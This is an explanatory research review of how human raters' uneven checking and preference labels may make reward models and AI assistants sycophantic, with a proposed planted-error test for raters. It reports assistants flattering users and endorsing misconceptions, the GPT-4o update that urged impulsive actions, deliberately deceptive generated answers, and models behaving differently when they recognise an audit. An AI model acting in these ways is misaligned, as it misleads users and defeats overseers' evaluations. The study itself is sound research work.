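Here $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the raters' actual preference probabilities and those the reward model implies, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.24 guarantees a positive gap when $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points, but not when it is 3. The guarantee is therefore of little use for small tilts, although the gap may still be positive without it.

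All of these results assume a reward model with unlimited data and an assistant that reaches the ideal solution. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of labels, and training stops short of the ideal or the assistant learns to exploit flaws in the scores. The theorems explain how a tilt can grow, but a developer would have to measure how large the effect is in a particular assistant.

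### Gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also looked for gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user either added a mistaken guess or challenged the assistant's previous answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 answers. It was instructed to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three reward models then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average agreeing answer scored higher than the average correcting one. The proportion was similar for all three, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

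On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher. Where they didn't, agreement may not be the only reason. The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. A reward model that scores an encouraging style highly would appear to favour agreement. Some prompts also had no real mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

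The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, had a different language model write new answers, and used best-of-N selection to choose among them. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative gap. A version of this model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version it started from.

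This result supports the part of the theory about how scores affect behaviour. It is less surprising because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The experiment included no information about the original raters, so it can't show whether the gaps came from uneven checking, a preference for agreement, or the reward models' mistakes.

### A tilt towards one side and a tilt towards the user

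A labelling project might try to solve the problem by recruiting equal numbers of raters from each side of a debate, which can cancel a tilt towards one side. If supporters of gun control choose the pro-control answer 56% of the time and opponents choose it 44% of the time, that answer wins half of all comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) is about hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. It shows that standard preference learning combines raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Opposite preferences from different raters therefore offset each other.

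The two sides must also be equally biased and supply the same number of labels. If opponents of gun control were the more biased group and chose their own side's answer 60% of the time, a pool with equal numbers would still favour their side slightly. Balancing the pool also doesn't recover the errors that raters missed. When only one answer contains an error, raters in a balanced pool choose the correct one 72.5% of the time, compared with 80% if they all checked both answers as carefully as they check answers they disagree with.

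Balance doesn't help if the prompt reveals the rater's opinion. In author-coupled labelling, supporters of gun control write prompts that show their support and then judge the answers, and opponents do the same with prompts that show their opposition. The reward model's input includes the prompt, so the opinion is no longer hidden and the two groups' preferences don't cancel. The table gives the results for the example, assuming every prompt reveals its author's view.

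| Who judges the answers | Agreeing answer wins on supporters' prompts | Agreeing answer wins on opponents' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters, half of them supporters | 50% | 50% |
| Other raters, 80% of them supporters | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| The author of each prompt | 56% | 56% |

If 80% of raters support gun control, the model learns to favour it no matter who is asking. If raters judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, the model learns to favour gun control when a supporter asks and to oppose it when an opponent asks. A report on those labels by political side would show a 50–50 split. The model may also agree with prompts on other subjects, because "agree with the prompt" is a simpler rule than a separate preference for every topic.

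### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labelling by independent raters. The conjecture depends on how much of the agreement tilt comes from self-agreement, where raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. If raters instead favour agreement because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, giving the prompt to someone else won't remove the preference. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers matching a user's views, which is compatible with both explanations. Independent raters also won't help much when most people share a misconception, as may be true of the one about muscle and fat.

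A direct test would give the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other people, and compare their choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence so far, from a comparison of three existing datasets. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-level scale. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. They did the same for inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

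| Dataset | Who judged | Gap in agreement | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

As the conjecture predicts, the preference for agreement is stronger in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where the judge was the user or acted as the user, than in Community Alignment. Ties explain part of the difference, since the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

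But the datasets differ in their questions, the kinds of claims they contain and the models that wrote the answers, as well as in who judged them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found large differences between the two datasets that the conjecture would group together. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

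Community Alignment is also an imperfect example of independent labelling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that its 3,603 raters first judged answers to the researchers' prompts, then wrote their own prompts and judged the answers to those. They were instructed to rely only on their own opinions, which if anything should encourage self-agreement. Comparing the two stages would keep the raters and instructions the same, although the prompts would still differ. The conjecture remains plausible, but the data can't yet separate author coupling from other differences between labelling projects.

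### Sycophancy from other sources

A sycophantic assistant trained on biased labels may not have gotten most of its sycophancy from those labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward.

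The results are evidence against the idea that preference training usually creates sycophancy, but they don't show that the preference labels were unbiased. By the formula above, a reward gap that would raise a model's rate of agreement with users by 27 points from 50% would raise it by only a few points from 90%. In the comparisons where sycophancy fell, though, the simplest explanation is that the training rewarded correction more than agreement.

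The answer may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Raters can't have caused this shift, because base models have only learned to predict text. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training. That training uses example answers as well as preferences, so raters' comparisons are only one possible cause.

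A reward gap can also arise without human raters. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three language models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, and fitted a reward to each model's rankings. The reward based on Gemma 3 12B's rankings still favoured sycophancy, while the one based on Qwen3 14B's was close to neutral and the one based on GPT-OSS 20B's penalised sycophancy. An auditor who finds that a reward model favours agreement therefore has to test the human raters before blaming them.

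## What ratings of AI assistants show

Many studies find that people rate AI answers higher when the answers agree with their views. To show asymmetric scrutiny, a study would have to record whether each rater agreed with an answer, and also how hard the rater checked it or which of its errors the rater found. Most studies of AI ratings don't record checking, so a preference for agreement explains their results as well as uneven checking does.

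### Agreement in Anthropic's comparisons

Sharma and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparisons to estimate how much each of 23 features changed the chance that the human preferred an answer, if the two answers were otherwise equal. From these features alone, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate set of comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

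No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, so the labels rewarded both accuracy and agreement.

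Uneven checking could produce an effect of this size, as it did for the invented rater who chose the agreeable answer 56% of the time. But a mild preference for agreement could produce the same figure, and the regression can't separate the two because it simply adds up one effect per feature. Only the effect of uneven checking depends on errors in the answers, so separating them would require a term for the interaction between agreement and error, as well as a better measure of error than GPT-4's rating of which answer was more truthful.

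The crowdworkers who judged these answers had also written the prompts, but they were playing a user and may not have held the opinions they expressed.

### Persuasive answers to false claims

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew which answer was true. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy (sound can travel through a vacuum) to hard (the sun is yellow when viewed from space). In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued that the user was right. To make the false answers persuasive, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

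Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The researchers defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, as a rough proxy for how likely a person would be to believe it. If the proxy is sound, raters shared the user's mistake more often on the hard items, and their choices fit the prior belief effect. But raters who had no opinion and were persuaded by a well-written paragraph would have made the same choices. The crowdworkers saw only the prompt and the two answers before choosing, so the data don't record what they believed.

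The test also couldn't detect whether crowdworkers look up some claims more than others, because the instructions told them not to check facts with outside sources. The researchers gave this instruction because they wanted to know how well people supervise answers in fields where they aren't experts. The crowdworkers also hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The result therefore shows that independent raters without tools sometimes choose a persuasive falsehood, and a labelling project can't fix that just by giving the prompt to someone other than its author.

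The researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, on the same misconceptions. It scored the false answer higher than a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% must therefore be due to the denials' lack of explanation, since adding one reversed most of the results.

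In a further test, the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge, one that always chose a truthful answer if there was one, would have picked a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time. So the reward model often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

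### When disagreement looks like bias

Political conversations are closer to the situations where psychologists have found asymmetric scrutiny, because people bring their own opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the ones that agreed. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

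Short conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and Rathje and colleagues traced this effect to the chatbots' one-sided presentation of facts. Participants therefore overlooked a real flaw in answers they agreed with, as asymmetric scrutiny would predict. Of all the studies of chatbot ratings, this one comes closest to showing that people miss errors on their own side. But participants may not have looked for one-sidedness in either chatbot. People can decide within seconds that a chatbot is biased because it defends a conclusion they reject, just as people in the British experiment judged arguments about as fast as they could read them.

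The experiments also showed that the one-sided facts changed what people believed, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. A preference label would not separate these two effects.

Disagreement doesn't always make an assistant look biased. Researchers led by Myra Cheng at Stanford had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Participants rated both kinds as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. This may be partly because the affirming answers rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed for two years, the model wrote that the user's actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The subject may also matter, since people may suspect bias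 more readily in politics than in advice about a quarrel.

People notice sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than the alternative by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. A labelling form whose only question is which answer is better doesn't prompt raters to consider sycophancy.

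### Higher marks for affirming answers

The Stanford research also measured how much affirmation raises an answer's ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a stranger's account of a quarrel, posted on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either affirmed the writer or agreed with the forum, and gave their ratings from the writer's point of view. In the other, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

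In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the affirming answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 involved more than 2,400 people and, according to Stanford, reached the same conclusions about trust and willingness to return.

These ratings are good evidence that people reward affirmation, but they provide little evidence about checking, because a quarrel between two people contains few claims that anyone could look up. They are also relevant to author-coupled labelling. Affirmation helped about as much in the experiment about a stranger as it did when participants' own conduct was at issue, which suggests that people don't reward only approval of their own conduct. However, asking participants to take the stranger's point of view may have made the quarrel feel like their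 own.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how an assistant's ratings change when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. They used instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that should judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A fourth version had no special instructions. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

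On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The default version scored higher than the objective one for satisfaction (4.41 against 3.76) and for trust (4.26 against 3.73). Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest this may be because the default was already quite agreeable.

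In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. The version that was least accurate under pressure was also among the better liked. However, the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, and participants may have disliked the tone.

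People seem able to take in an argument and still give a lower rating to the assistant that made it. Participants became less confident in their opinions in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of discussions with the default, though the overall test of differences between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. If raters behave the same way, a low rating doesn't mean that they found anything wrong with the answer.

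### When flattery backfires

Agreeing with users doesn't raise ratings in every experiment. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half of the chatbots adapted to the user's opinion and gave only arguments for it, while the other half kept presenting both sides. Within each half, some praised the user and others kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated the chatbot on several measures, including how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

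| Tone | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made a flattering chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one more authentic. Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, so in Sun and Wang's statistical model, combining flattery with agreement lowered trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. But praise also made the chatbot seem more like a person, and agreement made participants less defensive, and both effects were associated with higher trust. The experiment is therefore more a warning about obvious flattery than a contradiction of the Stanford results. Agreeing in a neutral tone, as many of the Stanford answers did, was an advantage in both sets of results.

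The measure of defensiveness combined four questions about anger with four about critical thoughts, one of which asked whether participants had looked for flaws in the way the chatbot presented information. People whose chatbot took their side scored 2.09, and people who heard both sides scored 2.75. This comes close to measuring asymmetric scrutiny, but only one of the eight questions concerns looking for flaws, and the reported score combines it with anger. Participants were also describing their own behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a log of what they did.

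### Which answers people check

Research on how ordinary users check facts provides some of the information missing from the ratings. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they verified them selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter described choosing whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter, for example checking a university essay but not a piece of trivia.

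Others decided whether to check an answer based on their impression of it. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another relied on gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. This habit would produce asymmetric scrutiny if the answers that seemed wrong were also the ones people disagreed with, but the survey didn't measure whether they were.

People's reports of how often they check AI answers should be treated with caution. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who said they always verified answers also admitted relying on AI summaries without question. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of roughly 1,000 people, 14 said they always verified chatbot answers, 39 said they never did, and the other 94.7% said they did so some of the time. The share of people claiming to check everything was 38% in one survey and about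 1% in the other, so the figures probably depend heavily on the question and on who answers it.

Recorded behaviour suggests that people rarely check the sources chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked whether people hovered over or clicked on these sources. Both rates were below 25% on every platform and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied and often agreed with an answer without opening a source, even on platforms whose references were less accurate.

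When checking is this rare, raters miss most errors in both agreeable and disagreeable answers, which limits how far apart the two detection rates can be. Suppose a rater checks 20% of disagreeable answers and 5% of agreeable ones, and always finds the error when a checked answer has one. If 40% of answers contain an error, the formula from the gun-control example predicts that the agreeable answer wins 53% of comparisons. That is 3 points above an even split, compared with 6 points when the rater caught 60% and 30% of errors, even though this rater checks disagreeable answers four times as often as agreeable ones. An auditor who looks only at the ratio of lookups could therefore overestimate the damage to the labels.

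*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that participants' personal tendency to check or not, whatever the context, was the most important influence on all three measures of verification. A few habitual checkers could therefore create a difference between supporters and opponents of a policy that researchers wrongly attribute to opinion. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, so two raters who make the same number of lookups can still catch different numbers of errors.

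The way an assistant presents an answer can also change how often people check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers displayed the model's uncertainty in several formats and logged, for each question, whether participants clicked a link or searched the web. Showing uncertainty at the level of relations led participants to click fewer links than showing no uncertainty. One participant explained that the tool seemed to have already summarised all the key information. A similar display in a labelling interface could reduce checking by all raters, whatever their opinions.

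Users differ from paid raters in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Users often care whether an answer is right because they will act on it. Raters may be told to check answers and paid for the time, or they may be told not to check, like the crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case involving user feedback and sycophancy in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

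OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

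OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. In a small trial that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

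OpenAI's account of the episode supports the claim that thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the episode is often cited as proof of a broader claim, that human ratings make assistants sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the change came from the thumbs data and how much from the other adjustments. Its remark about the primary reward signal also shows that training signals can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it, though the company doesn't say whether that signal came from human raters.

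Neither statement covers whether users checked the answers. Uneven checking is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour OpenAI describes, because encouragement to act on an impulse contains no statistic to look up. A user who gives such a reply a thumbs-up is more likely to be rewarding how it felt. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and others from the same year that found a similar preference. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving them towards false beliefs or actions that conflicted with their own values than to a baseline helpful assistant.

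### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

Developers report progress since the GPT-4o update, but they do not measure it on a shared scale. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Pushing too hard against agreement can apparently create a different fault, and raters who dislike that fault might then have good reason to prefer agreeable answers.

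OpenAI promised in 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for hallucinations, obeying restrictions and avoiding deceptive interactions with users, but no heading for sycophancy in the safety and alignment chapters. OpenAI may test for it under another heading or without publishing the result.

Tests by outside researchers show that the problem persists in some recent models. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of opinion questions with no special instructions, and it took the user's side on 72–80% of them. An assistant that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and larger ones may do better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 30 decision tasks and defines sycophancy mainly as giving more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. On two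 further measures, agreement and flattery, chatbots were sycophantic on average, with no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Scores from developers' own tests may also not reflect how models behave in ordinary use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the company for not estimating how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a sycophancy test might flatter less than usual, but the published figures don't show whether that happens.

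### The missing measurement

Searches of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that measured whether the time raters spend checking an AI answer, or what they look up, depends on whether they agree with it.

Researchers have studied how prior opinions affect scrutiny and how people check AI answers, but they have done so separately. Edwards and Smith timed people reading arguments they agreed and disagreed with, but the participants couldn't look anything up. The studies of chatbot users logged clicks and searches on real AI answers, but aimed to explain trust and the effects of interface design, not the effect of prior opinions. To study both together, a labelling project would need to ask raters for their opinions and log their lookups on the same set of answers, including some with errors its organizers already know about.

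## Testing a group of raters for unequal checking

One of the most direct measurements of asymmetric scrutiny comes from an accidental error in the test manuscript used for *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977). Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a report on whether rewards undermine children's interest in an activity, which behaviourists mostly denied. All the reviewers received the same introduction and methods, but some saw results that supported the behaviourist view, while others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. The methods mistakenly described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw supportive results pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw contradictory results.

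The numbers are small, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their journal instead of asking them. Among reviewers who saw ambiguous results, the pattern reversed, with 54% noticing the problem when the report's discussion favoured behaviourism and 29% when it didn't.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a larger trial in which Emerson, Warme and colleagues planted errors in a manuscript. The 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedic journals, each assessed one of two versions that differed only in the main finding. On average, reviewers found 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. The same method would also work for testing whether raters check less carefully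 when they agree with a conclusion, which is a different bias from favouring positive results.

A labelling project can do the same with AI answers. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested human and model judges for four biases: overlooking misinformation, and what they call gender, authority and beauty bias. None of these depends on whether the judge agrees with the answer, so a test for asymmetric scrutiny also has to establish what each rater believes.

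### Asking raters what they believe

The project should first survey raters for their opinion on every topic in the test, some weeks before the labelling work, as Edwards and Smith did. Raters who state their views just before judging may try to stay consistent with those views, or may guess the purpose of the test and check more carefully than usual.

Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, propose asking raters for their opinions after the task. Workers first label statements on 10 controversial topics as biased or neutral, with two statements on each side of every topic. They then say how far they agree with a central claim, such as that abortion should be legal. This order can't prime the raters, but the statements they have just read may change the opinions they report. The order may matter little for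 simple ratings, since Deans-Browne and Singmann got the same result either way, but nobody has shown that this is also true for checking.

The survey should ask raters whether they agree with the specific claim, because their party is a poor substitute. Suppose raters find 30% of the errors in answers they agree with and 60% in answers they disagree with, and the auditor guesses their views on gun control from their party. If the guess is wrong for 20% of raters, the measured rates are 36% and 54%, so the gap appears to be 18 points instead of 30.

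Raters with no opinion on a topic are also useful, because they show how hard each error is to find for someone who doesn't care which side is right.

### Mirrored items with planted errors

In a mirrored pair about gun control, one answer could report that a state's gun deaths fell 33% after a new law, from 400 to 300 a year. The answer with the opposite conclusion could report that a state's gun deaths rose 33%, from 400 to 500. Both changes are actually 25%, and a rater needs the same arithmetic to catch either error.

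An arithmetic error tests only whether raters read carefully. To test whether they look things up, the project can plant the same wrong fact in both answers, for example by dating Australia's National Firearms Agreement to 1998 instead of 1996. The fact should matter to the argument, or raters may reasonably ignore the error.

The two answers also need the same tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers measured this against their own careful annotations of 300 examples for each type of error. If the pro-control answer in a mirrored pair sounds more certain, raters will tend to miss more of its errors, whatever their opinion.

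Before the test, raters with no opinion should try to find the errors. An error that almost all or almost none of them find can't reveal much difference between the two sides. Errors that about half of them find leave the most room for a gap in either direction.

### Random assignment and what to record

The test should show raters both answers together, as in an ordinary preference comparison. For each pair, the project randomly chooses whether the pro-control or the anti-control answer contains the error, and corrects the same mistake in the other. Each rater sees only one version of a pair, since anyone who saw both would notice the changed number. The order of the answers should also be random. Planted errors should make up only a small part of the queue, or raters will start to expect them.

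Raters then mark the words that are wrong and explain the mistake. A box labelled "contains an error" isn't enough, because raters may tick it just because they dislike an answer. In the experiments for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt, even though they were instructed to judge factual accuracy separately.

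Counting all of a rater's marks is an unreliable way to measure checking, because many of the marks may be wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 of the problems that crowdworkers had marked in texts and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct. An auditor should therefore count only the planted errors that a rater identifies.

Some pairs should contain no planted error, to measure false alarms. Suppose that in answers a rater disagrees with, the rater objects to a particular number 60% of the time when it is wrong and 40% of the time when it is right. In answers the rater agrees with, the figures are 30% and 10%. The rater catches errors twice as often in answers they disagree with, but an error raises the chance of an objection by 20 percentage points in both groups. This rater may be quicker to complain about answers they disagree with without being any better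 at telling right numbers from wrong ones.

The labelling software should also log how long raters spend on each answer, what they search for and which pages they open. The log has to link each lookup to an answer, because a total of ten searches could mean five about each statistic, or ten about the anti-control statistic and none about the other.

Asking raters to list errors can change their labels. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that when people first checked answers for specific errors, their overall scores matched those errors more closely than other people's scores did. To also measure how unequal checking affects its ordinary labels, a project should have one group find errors and a different group only choose the better answer.

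### How many judgments the test needs

The comparison has two arms: judgments where the planted error is in the agreeable answer, and judgments where it is in the disagreeable one. Let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the shares of errors that raters find in each, and $\bar{c}$ the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})} + 0.84\sqrt{c_A(1-c_A) + c_D(1-c_D)}\right)^2}{(c_D - c_A)^2}$$

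judgments. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power.

| Found in agreeable answers | Found in disagreeable answers | Judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 36% | 54% | 119 |
| 45% | 55% | about 390 |

The third row is the earlier example of guessing opinions from party, which almost triples the size of the test. The last row shows that detecting small gaps takes a large test. A project should decide in advance how small a gap it cares about, based on how much the gap would affect its labels. Suppose 40% of answers contain an error. If raters catch 45% of the errors in agreeable answers and 55% in disagreeable ones, the agreeable answer wins 52% of comparisons. If those rates are 30% and 60%, it wins 56%.

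A test that uses only the labels is less sensitive. When only one answer contained an error, the rater in the earlier example chose the correct answer 65% or 80% of the time, depending on the side. Detecting that difference takes 138 judgments per arm instead of 42.

These figures assume every judgment is independent, which in practice requires a different rater for each one. If raters in one arm each make $m$ judgments, the total number of judgments has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 10 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 42 becomes 80 and 390 becomes about 740. If each rater judges errors on both sides, differences in general skill largely cancel out, but raters may still differ in how unevenly they check, and more judgments from the same few people can't make up for that.

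*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) used simulated ratings to show that statistical power drops sharply when fewer annotators rate the same number of documents and make the same number of judgments. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a leading language-processing conference, with three workers and 100 items, was underpowered unless the effect was quite large. The paper recommends simulating the experiment before running it, with realistic variation between raters and between items.

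The choice between more items and more raters per item depends partly on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), extra ratings of the same item helped less when the measure only recorded which system won each item. For a test of unequal checking, adding new raters is usually better if the conclusion is meant to apply to the whole pool of raters.

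A test with an 80% chance of detecting a gap may still measure it imprecisely. With 42 judgments per arm and observed rates of 30% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 50 points. A test of that size would also miss a real gap between rates of 45% and 55% about 85% of the time, so finding no gap would be poor evidence that the raters check evenly.

### Comparing the two sides

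Even in carefully made pairs, one error can be harder to find than the other. Suppose all raters, whatever their opinion, find the error in the anti-control answer 70% of the time and the one in the pro-control answer 40% of the time. Supporters of gun control then find errors 30 percentage points more often in answers they disagree with than in answers they agree with, and opponents find them 30 points less often. The average of the two gaps is zero, which is correct. But if 80% of the raters are supporters and the auditor pools all the judgments, the detection rates are 64% for answers raters disagree with and 46% for answers they agree with, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the errors.

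A statistical model can correct for this by estimating how good each rater is and how easy each error is:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{found})}{1-P(\text{found})} = a + bD + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{item}}$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the error is in a disagreeable answer and 0 if it is in an agreeable one. The term $u$ is higher for raters who find more errors in general, and $v$ is higher for errors that are easier to find. The coefficient $b$ measures unequal checking. For a typical rater and error, $b$ is about 1.25 if the chance of finding the error rises from 30% in an agreeable answer to 60% in a disagreeable one.

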